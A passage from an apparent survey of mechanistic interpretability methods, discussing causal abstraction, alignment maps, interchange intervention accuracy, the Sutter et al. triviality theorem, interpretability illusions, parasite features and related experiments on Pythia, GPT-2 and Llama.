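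A high IIA in these experiments means that a smaller network behaves like a larger one under swaps. It doesn't mean that the smaller network is easy to understand, since its variables are still the original network's units. Asiaee says the logic task confirms that the method recovers the circuit's true structure, which combines an AND and an OR. But the reported scores only compare the two networks and don't show that any unit stands for the AND or the OR.

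### When compression favours causes

Under some conditions, the shortest description does match the causal structure. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, use data on physical health and sleep quality from several countries as an example. Suppose health and sleep each have four levels. Recording the share of people at each level of health takes three numbers, because the fourth follows from the others. Recording the shares at each level of sleep, for each level of health, takes another 12. The total is 15 whether the description starts with health or sleep, so the data from one country give no reason to prefer either direction.

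Now suppose that ten countries differ in how healthy people are, but health affects sleep in the same way everywhere. Starting with health takes ten small tables and one shared large one:

10 × 3 + 12 = 42 numbers

Starting with sleep usually means that both tables change from country to country:

10 × (3 + 12) = 150 numbers

The shorter description has health as the cause, and nobody had to say what differed between the countries.

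Liang and colleagues prove that storing separate rules takes much less space than storing one table of every combination when there are many variables or very precise measurements. They also prove that if a few rules are enough for many situations, listing them once and reusing them is shorter than choosing a rule separately for each situation.

These results depend on several assumptions. The data must come from several environments that share most of their rules. The amount of data must also be limited, because with unlimited data the model's length hardly matters next to the data's. The programs must have a particular form, and the coding language must make reused parts short to describe. Liang and colleagues describe another language that stores every distribution as a full table of the same size, which removes any preference for causal descriptions.

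Liang and colleagues ran small experiments on artificial data. In one, they simulated ten environments with ten samples each, and the shortest descriptions tended to use few rules but used more as the number of samples grew. The direction of cause was given in advance, so this experiment tested how many rules compression would keep, not whether it would find the direction. In another, either direction could fit the data equally well, and the shortest descriptions used fewer rules than the process that had generated the data. They call what compression finds "algorithmic causality", a property of the chosen program that they say is weaker than causality in the usual sense because it rests on correlations. They leave open whether language models learn rules in this way.

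Their result is about compressing data, but an explanation has to describe the network. As with the running-parity program, length can pick out the right description of a network if the description must also cover interventions. In the mirror-image case where the system computes y from x, researchers can add runs in which they set m themselves. The equation y = 3x + 2 still fits every run, but y = 1.5m + 0.5 needs a list of exceptions that grows with each intervention.

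## Which mappings from network to algorithm should count

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function of a network's activations as an alignment map, including nonlinear functions as well as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that with this much freedom, a network that meets a few general conditions can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. A perfect match is then no evidence about which algorithm the network follows, so researchers have to decide which maps should count before they can learn anything from a match.

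### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions and makes five assumptions:

- Someone could number the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of all the points on a line.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so two inputs never produce identical activations.
- Every layer leaves every answer open. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
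- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have an activation to itself, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one activation to spare.
- The network performs the task correctly.

In theory, a language model with a huge vocabulary may have words that it can never rank first, in which case the assumption that it can give every answer would be false. Grivas and colleagues found in 2022 that this is rare in practice.

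The assumption about keeping inputs apart matters most here because the hand-made network that compares two pairs violates it, so the theorem does not apply to that network. Its first inner layer loses the information that the running-parity program needs for R₂, so no map can make that program fit.

Trained networks are less likely to give two inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a network trained on the same task, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. They also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended this proof to trained transformers, assuming that the functions inside them are smooth and that training starts from random weights.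 They made billions of comparisons in six language models without finding two prompts that produced the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

### A map that makes running parity fit

A small change to the hand-made network is enough to bring the running-parity program back. Suppose an engineer adds a fifth unit to the first inner layer,

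h₅ = 8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

and no other unit reads it. The network reaches its answers exactly as before, but h₅ now gives each of the 16 inputs its own number, from 0 to 15. The method of the proof then produces a map under which this layer holds R₂:

1. Re-express the activations for each input so that every new coordinate equals that input's number. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (3, 3, 3, 3, 3).
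2. Let the first new coordinate stand for R₂. It identifies the input, so anyone can work out R₂ from it.
3. Swap this coordinate. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 1), the result is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). No input produces this point, so the map can still send it anywhere.
4. Work out what the running-parity program predicts for this swap, which is "different", and send the point to activations that make the network output "different". One choice is h₁ = 1, h₂ = h₃ = h₄ = 0 and h₅ = 100.
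5. Do the same for the other 239 mixed points, with a new value of h₅ each time so that no two points share the same activations.

The program now matches the network for all 256 combinations of base and source, compared with only half of them without h₅. The general proof applies the same idea layer by layer and uses the spare activations to carry the values of earlier variables forward. There are always enough activations to choose from, because if one setting clearly produces an answer, all settings close enough to it do too.

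The network contributed to this match only by keeping the inputs apart and being able to give both answers. The program made all the predictions for the 240 mixed points, and the map only passed them on. The same method would work for any other variable that can be calculated from the inputs. Adding h₅ did not change how the network does its task, yet it allowed a program that no map could match before to get a perfect score. This is a good reason to think that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps does not capture what people mean by how a network works.

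### What flexible maps found in practice

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps the way DAS trains rotations, but with a reversible network in place of the rotation. A reversible network is a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, and adding layers makes it more flexible.

The first experiments used small networks trained to compare two pairs. When the maps were rotations, the scores for the two equalities (whether the items in each pair were equal) fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored them. When the maps were reversible networks, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even when the small networks had random weights.

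One algorithm, which stores the first object itself rather than the result of a comparison, scored about 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it never got above 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. The information was probably there in a form that was hard to use, because the network being explained had shrunk the differences between objects to almost nothing without removing them. In its first layer, the closest inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest inputs that differed in an equality were about 0.011 apart.

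The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. If p, q and r each record whether a pair of objects is equal, the following two programs always give the same answer:

(p AND q) OR (q AND r)

q AND (p OR r)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the two inner variables of the first program in its second layer, and another to store those of the second program. They then tested both programs on both networks.

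| The network's known program | Its IIA with a linear map | The rival's IIA with a linear map | With a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 100% | about 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 100% | about 65% | Both 100% |

Linear maps identified the right program both times, and flexible maps lost the distinction.

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which John gives away an apple and the answer is Mary. The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver should change the answer to John.

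Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to do this. But with a flexible map, the algorithm also matched the two smaller models, with 31 million and 70 million weights, and it scored 100% on models of all four sizes when their weights were random. It scored somewhat lower on the small trained models than on the random ones, perhaps because the trained models' activations had become too similar to one another.

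An algorithm can match a model that cannot do the task, even though the theorem assumes that the network gets the task right. That assumption matters only when the swap leaves the activations unchanged. A swap between two different sentences can produce a point that the model never reaches by itself, and a map that has learned the task can send this point to activations that give the right answer.

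How flexible the map had to be depended on how far the model had been trained. For the largest model, a map built from an eight-layer reversible network matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, and a linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. So we could tell a good deal about whether the model had learned the task from the simplest map that worked, but nothing from the score of a flexible map, which was high even before learning began.

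The test sentences were not in the training data, but they used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the maps could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. The trained model still matched it perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. The map for the random model had apparently memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new names is therefore useful, but a map that contained the algorithm itself, rather than a table of its answers, could also pass.

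### Rocks that compute

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, similarly argued that almost any object implements any computation if implementing it only requires a mapping from the object's states to the computation's. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. Someone could label the first with the first state of a word processor, the second with the second, and so on, and conclude that the rock is running the word processor.

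David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a mapping between whole states is too weak. He represented a computation's state as a list of components and required each component to have a counterpart in the object. The counterparts must also affect one another as the components do. A series of labels for a warming rock doesn't meet this requirement, because the labels don't specify what would happen if one part of the rock were in a different state.

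Constructive abstraction places the same requirements on a network's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an "even stronger triviality argument" than Putnam's and Searle's. The argument avoids Chalmers's answer because the alignment map determines what counts as a part. In the network with h₅, the part that stood for R₂ was a coordinate that exists only because someone wrote the running-parity program into the map.

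### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. The proof then no longer works, because a linear map cannot handle each mixed point separately. Once a researcher has chosen the directions to swap, the map determines the result of every swap. The experiments also support this remedy, since linear maps found the right program in the networks with known algorithms, and their scores on Pythia rose roughly as the model learned the task.

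Sutter and colleagues say this might incline people to believe that networks encode information linearly, but acknowledge that they cannot turn that intuition into an argument. Researchers who allow only linear maps have assumed the linear representation hypothesis, so their successes are weak evidence for it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of a task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant variables are encoded linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

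A linear search will miss variables that a network doesn't encode linearly. Csordás and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. There, the direction of a vector records which symbol occurred, and its size records the position. Suppose a symbol's vector has size 1 in the first position and 0.1 in the second. If the symbol occurs in both, the network stores 1.1 along a single direction. No linear map can give the two positions separate directions, so a linear intervention can't swap the symbol in one position without affecting the other.

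Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Researchers have reported that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that non-linear probes for sentence structure work better than linear ones. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap everything in that plane at once. Olah and Jermyn pointed out in 2024 that the linear representation hypothesis allows features with several dimensions, as long as they add and scale linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly treat the circle of days as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

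The choice of variable can also affect whether an encoding looks linear. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear encoding for a causal variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues wrote in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that evidence for non-linear encoding was growing and justified non-linear maps. They also showed that even linear maps can produce false matches. The two claims about encoding are compatible, because much of the evidence for non-linear encoding is about what information the activations contain and how they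 are arranged. It doesn't show that later layers use that information as a variable.

To show that, researchers would have to swap the variable using a non-linear map, and the theorem makes such a test easy to pass. For example, the non-linear steps that raised the score of the variable for a city's country in Llama may have computed the country instead of finding it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, in which linear maps may miss variables that the network has and flexible maps may find ones that it doesn't. Maps with a specific form, such as "size records position", seem a better way to look for non-linear variables, because with few adjustable numbers they are less able to supply the algorithm themselves.

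### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map makes it match. They test this position on a circuit, M*, that compares two pairs in an unusual way:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if both pairs have the same relation, otherwise 0

C = D₂

M* computes the first equality and the final answer, but it never computes the second equality as a separate value. Yet the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results matches M* under a short translation:

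B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0

The table shows an interchange intervention on B₁.

| Run | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | same |
| Base, with B₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |

The algorithm predicts the answer "different". Copying D₁, D₂ or both from the source to the base would have left the answer at "same". To get the right answer, the translation had to overwrite D₂, which holds the final answer, with the result of comparing B₁ and B₂. This comparison is the algorithm's last step, and in this test the map carries it out. Nothing in M* reads D₁.

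Many people would say that M* doesn't really follow the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation rather than implementation. The translation meets the interventionist standard for M* because someone can use it to set B₁, leave B₂ alone and predict the answer. Other philosophers would allow a mapping to use only natural parts of a system, or only parts that represent something on independent grounds. Geiger, Harding and Icard object that interventionism alone gives no reason for such limits. They suggest that a good explanation may also need to predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

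They even see the theorem as constructive, because its proof shows how to control a network by means of any algorithm. But this adds little control. In the hand-made network with h₅, anyone who can overwrite h₁ to h₄ can already produce either answer without knowing anything about running parity. Their reply keeps the definition of implementation simple, but they concede that a match under an arbitrary map explains little.

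In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger prove a theorem that helps to identify what is odd about M*. The theorem applies to a network in which each high-level variable already has its own block of coordinates. Researchers can re-express each block by any invertible function, linear or not, and rearrange the coordinates without breaking any constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Every other re-expression breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

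Their example of a re-expression that fails resembles M*. It takes two variables, X₁ and X₂, that are each 0 or 1, and defines

Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂

Y₂ = X₂

Setting X₁ to 0, which used to set one variable to a fixed value, now means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁. Likewise, setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm means fixing D₁ at 1 in M* and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that compares A₃ and A₄.

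By this standard, mixing blocks makes a map unsafe, but non-linearity alone does not. However, the result helps only a little in finding the blocks. The rotation that reveals x + y in the adder mixes two activations, so it also falls outside the safe class if each activation is its own block. A researcher who rejected all mixing could study only single activations and would miss x + y.

### Counting the map as part of the explanation

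Researchers using probes faced a similar problem. A simple probe may fail to find information in a network, while a complicated one may memorise the answers or work them out itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to control for how much a probe can memorise. Pimentel and colleagues reported the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly, and Voita and Titov used description length, which penalises complex probes. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved and that alignment maps have revived it.

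A score for causal abstraction could count bits in a similar way. If L again stands for length in bits, one possible score is

total = L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(failed swaps, given the algorithm and the map)

For example, to test B₁ in the hand-made network with h₅, a researcher has to specify which of the five activations to swap, which takes five bits, and every swap succeeds. Testing R₂ with an equally simple map takes five bits for the location and up to 256 more to record which swaps fail, since half of them do. The elaborate map from the proof has no failures, but it has to contain the right answer for each of the 240 mixed points, which takes 240 bits as a plain list. So it saves very little, because most of the bits move from the list of failures into the map. Replacing the list with a copy of the running-parity program could shorten the map, but it would still be longer than the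 map for B₁.

Limiting the length of a map works well in a tiny network, but there is no agreed way to do it in large ones. A map's length depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has shown how much an extra layer in a reversible network must improve accuracy to be justified. A limit on length would also exclude different maps than a limit to linear maps would. A rotation of one layer of Alpaca can take many bits to describe, while the translation for M* is non-linear but consists of a single comparison. A length limit loose enough to allow useful rotations would probably also allow M*.

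Méloux and colleagues suggest safeguards that don't involve measuring length: giving each variable a separate part of the system, intervening on several variables at once, and overwriting the unmapped variables. They say these measures reduce the problem of contrived maps without eliminating it. The theorem already requires separate parts and covers interventions on several variables, so the first two safeguards can't rule out the maps it describes. Overwriting the unmapped variables goes further, because the proof doesn't cover what happens when they take arbitrary values. But that test can also reject a correct algorithm, as the units g₁ to g₄ showed.

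Any limit on the complexity of maps brings a form of brevity back into the causal criterion, so interventions alone no longer decide which algorithm a network follows. Supporters of the compression view could say this partly vindicates them. But the limit applies to the map rather than the algorithm, and a short map is useful only if the swaps succeed. The two programs for comparing pairs are equally long, but one needs a much longer map than the other because of how the network's units affect its output.

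## Whether passing the intervention test shows how the network works

Allowing only short or linear maps excludes matches that depend on a list of answers hidden in the map. But even swapping activations along a single direction can produce the predicted output by a route the network never uses in ordinary runs.

### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three inner units:

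h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output through h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, which is correct, and swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. Another option is to swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, and the swap adds half of that difference to each unit. The activations become h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also gives the correct output, though it leaves h₃ unchanged, because it takes information about the source from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

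Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives Mary an apple. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model uses the position of the repeated name and found that the feed-forward step in layer 8 contributes little. This step expands the activations to 3,072 numbers and combines them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position among those 3,072 activations and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output.

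They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the percentage by which each swap reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

| What the swap replaced | Share of the lead removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
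| All activations in the feed-forward step | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward step, most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and swapping everything at once slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model and the feed-forward direction is an "interpretability illusion". They also replaced the feed-forward step's weights with random numbers, which erased what the step had learned, and still found a direction there with an even stronger effect.

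They expect such directions wherever a feed-forward step lies between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream. The step receives the variable, so some of its activations will correlate with that variable. The step also writes to the residual stream, so some direction in its activations can affect the later part.

Some directions in the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that a method for editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store them.

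### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the later parts of a network usually ignore some directions, but nothing prevents the earlier parts from using them. A real variable can therefore lie partly along these directions, and removing that component would weaken a good match.

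Wu and colleagues show this with h₃ itself. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the one unit that carries the signal. However, this result depends on scale. A swap normally uses a direction of length 1, and the second part is shorter. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it. Rescaling changes the output to 5, which removes the discrepancy, although they say it makes the discrepancy larger. The suspect direction between h₁ and h₂ gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The check therefore rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it, so Wu and colleagues are right that it cannot identify the faithful one in this network.

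They also regard an IIA of 4% as finding nothing. The other measure can be misleading, since a swap that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so swaps along three such directions together could change the answer.

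The reply is more damaging to the experiment on facts, where the researchers derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The matching high-level model is trivial, since it just returns the source's answer.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward step might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case the swap disturbs only one of them. They think this unlikely, because it would have to happen in a great many layers. They also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's inner layer makes the suspect direction the faithful one, so the distinction is artificial there. In a real network, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

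The two sides later moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024). Its new abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to such swaps. The result with random weights remains the best evidence for the original worry, because it does not depend on how we judge directions that the network ignores.

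### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues extend the argument to directions the network does use. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key next to the counter is" and "the keys next to the counter are". Someone adds one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

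An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping along the combined direction from "The woman next to the counter" to "The man next to the counter" then pushes the model towards "are". Anyone who looked only at the swap would think the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

A parasite feature combines two causally unrelated directions. The discriminating direction separates inputs by some property, and the steering direction changes the output. Unlike the dormant unit h₂, the steering direction normally makes verbs agree with plural subjects. In a real model, the discriminating direction may also have a normal function, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The reply's defence of ignored directions therefore doesn't settle the question.

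Sutter and colleagues argue that the combination is unfaithful because the two directions operate independently. They accept as evidence of independence either that the properties are unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are in English, or that moving along the discriminating direction does not move the boundary between outputs. They concede that independence is hard to define exactly in a neural network.

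Their theorem gives three conditions under which a linear map can find a parasite feature:

- **Steering:** the network gives one output whenever its activations lie above a threshold t along the steering direction, and the other output whenever they lie below −t.
- **Discrimination:** along the discriminating direction, all inputs with the property lie above some value d, and all inputs without it lie below −d.
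- **Separation:** the two directions are not parallel, and gap ÷ spread is greater than (max + t) ÷ 2d.

Here gap is the smallest distance between any input and a steering threshold, max is the largest distance of any input from zero along the steering direction, and spread is the largest difference within either group along the discriminating direction. A linear map can take the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction, multiply it by a number k, and add the result along the steering direction. The third condition makes sure that some k satisfies

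(max + t) ÷ 2d < k < gap ÷ spread

A swap between groups may not change the output if k is too small, and a swap within a group may wrongly change it if k is too large.

Suppose the gender neuron's value is between 1.1 and 1.3 for feminine subjects and between −1.3 and −1.1 for masculine ones. All the subjects are singular, with a value of −1 along the number direction. The verb is plural above 0.5 and singular below −0.5. With d = 1, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 works. If k is 1, swapping a feminine subject into a sentence with a masculine one moves the value along the number direction from −1 to at least 1.2, which makes the verb plural. Swaps between subjects of the same gender move it by at most 0.2.

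A rotation cannot multiply the difference in this way, because it must read and write along the same direction. If the two original directions are at right angles, a rotation that uses the direction halfway between them carries only half of the gender difference into the number direction. In this example the number reading rises to between 0.1 and 0.3, which is not enough. The theorem for rotations therefore requires d to be greater than max + t. It also requires the largest differences within a group along the two directions to add up to less than twice the gap. Doubling the gender readings would meet both conditions, so restricting maps to rotations makes parasite features harder to find but does not rule them out.

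The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm, which they don't in the gender example. Swapping between two feminine subjects leaves the verb singular, although the algorithm predicts a plural, so a full set of swaps would expose the mistake. The risk of accepting a false algorithm is greater when it gives the right answers.

### Gender in Pythia and the carried 1 in Llama

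Sutter and colleagues tested both kinds of case with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations, applies another linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swaps the first of those two.

For the gender task, they trained maps for the one-billion-weight version of Pythia on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number in many layers, and had more effect than rotations. They measured the effect as the change in the odds of a plural verb against a singular one, because many verbs can follow the same subject.

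The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5b, where the best map multiplied the odds of the intended number by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. Rotations may therefore have found a parasite feature there too, though Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

The second task involves a variable that researchers had reason to expect, unlike the implausible idea that gender controls verb number. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, recording whether their sum exceeds 9, and if so adding 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers had failed to find the carried 1 using rotations.

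For example, the base could be 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. Copying the carry variable from the source should change the base's answer to 81. The more flexible maps could produce this change, most successfully in layer 20. Their success might have meant they had found a variable too complicated for rotations.

Sutter and colleagues moved inputs to points across the two-dimensional plane each map had picked out and plotted how the output changed. In both tasks, the two groups of inputs were separate but lay in the same region, where the output did not change. The regions that produced the two altered outputs lay in other directions, so moving from one group of inputs to the other did not switch between those outputs.

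They made the same plot for a variable that Pythia does need, whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement. In this plot, singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. A linear map can change the angle between two directions, so the right angles in the first two plots mean little by themselves. The more informative difference is that only the real variable placed the inputs in the regions for their own outputs.

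They also removed the plane found for the carried 1 from Llama's activations. Accuracy was 98.8% without it and 99.1% with it. Removing random planes gave 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. Nearly half of all two-digit sums need a carry, so if Llama relied on this plane to carry, removing it should have caused many wrong answers. The plane may still play a minor role, since accuracy fell slightly. Sutter and colleagues warn that networks can compensate for missing parts, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't rely on this plane to carry. Llama may still represent the carried 1 somewhere else, or in a non-linear form.

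### Activations that no input produces

Swaps can also mislead by putting a network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when this matters.

For example, if all the activations for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that at least one such swap will leave the region of natural activations unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured the effect in three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the version used in the Alpaca study. In all three, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other.

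Some of these differences are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference to the output, even if 2 never occurs together with the other activations. More generally, a change is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect any later computation. The same change may still undermine a claim about an intermediate step.

Their example of a harmful difference uses a small network that sorts inputs into types A and B. It answers A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the two types' average activations. For one of the two B inputs, this makes the network answer A, but only by activating the third unit. The result seems to confirm that the researcher has found how the network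 recognises A, even though no natural A input activates that unit.

If the researcher moves the altered activations to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the third unit becomes inactive and the answer returns to B. But this correction also creates a state that neither A input produces, because the mixture lies halfway between their activations.

Some harmful effects of an intervention appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third possible answer, C, to the network. After the intervention, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the intervention, it doesn't answer C for any of these inputs unless the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

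Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training maps to keep altered activations close to natural ones. The training penalizes the difference between the result of each swap and the average of natural activations that should have the same variable values. In the Alpaca study's task, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In simulated data, maps trained this way also worked better on groups of inputs left out of training. But Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful differences from harmless ones.

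Keeping activations close to natural ones would not exclude every parasite feature either. A swap that makes a singular subject produce a plural verb may move the activations to where they normally lie for plural subjects, even though it does so by using gender.

### Two inputs that always agree

A puzzle posted on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, needs neither unusual activations nor a learned map. A low-level model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and computes its output in two steps:

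X₃ = X₁

output = X₃

The second input has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and someone proposes a high-level model in which Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines the output. They read Y₂ from X₃, but mistakenly read Y₁ from X₂.

The abstraction passes the intervention test. On (0, 0), for example, setting Y₂ to 1 makes the high-level model output 1, and setting X₃ to 1 has the same effect on the low-level model, while Y₁ and X₂ stay at 0. But the explanation is wrong about which input causes the output. On the new input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 because X₂ is 0, but the actual output is 1.

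One objection is that the abstraction is valid for the inputs under consideration because the two models agree on all of them. A commenter suggests stating the condition X₁ = X₂ as part of the explanation, since many useful explanations hold only for typical inputs. The author replies that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still be wrong. We look inside a network to learn how it computes its answers, and X₂ plays no part in computing them.

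The author's answer is convincing about the explanation, but the puzzle depends on which interventions the definition covers. The post allows interventions only on the inner variable. Setting X₂ alone to 1 on the input (0, 0) leaves the output at 0, but setting Y₁ to 1 makes the high-level model output 1. The abstraction would fail under a definition that included the intervention on X₂ alone.

Changing one property at a time can be much harder with real text. If two properties always occur together in the test sentences, swapping activations between those sentences may not show which one the network uses. In the discussion, the author says that interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. *Position* (2026) argues that they should also state these assumptions. One such assumption for activation swaps is that the tested parts account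 for all causal routes to the output.

### Further checks

Researchers can remove a variable they have found to test whether the network needs it. Worse performance on the task is useful evidence that it does, but unchanged performance is harder to interpret. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that counterfactual tests can miss causes when each is sufficient on its own. For example, if two parts of Llama each signalled the carried 1, removing either might change nothing even though the model used both. Removing both together would be a better test, if researchers knew where they were.

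Researchers can also check whether later parts of the network read the direction. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues identified the direction in the residual stream that most influenced the three attention heads that choose the name. Its cosine similarity to the direction found by DAS was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score about 0.03. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because earlier parts of the network cannot send information around it. This is sensible, but Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features in the residual stream too, so finding a direction there does not guarantee that the network uses it.

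Testing on new inputs reveals maps that have memorised particular examples, but it may not reveal a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues trained a map in Llama to make a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model judged the sentence positive or negative. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences appeared in the training data. Swapping topics still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37, because the model separates new words by topic just as it does old ones. More useful test inputs would separate the proposed variable from whatever else varies with it, as (1, 0) does in the LessWrong puzzle.

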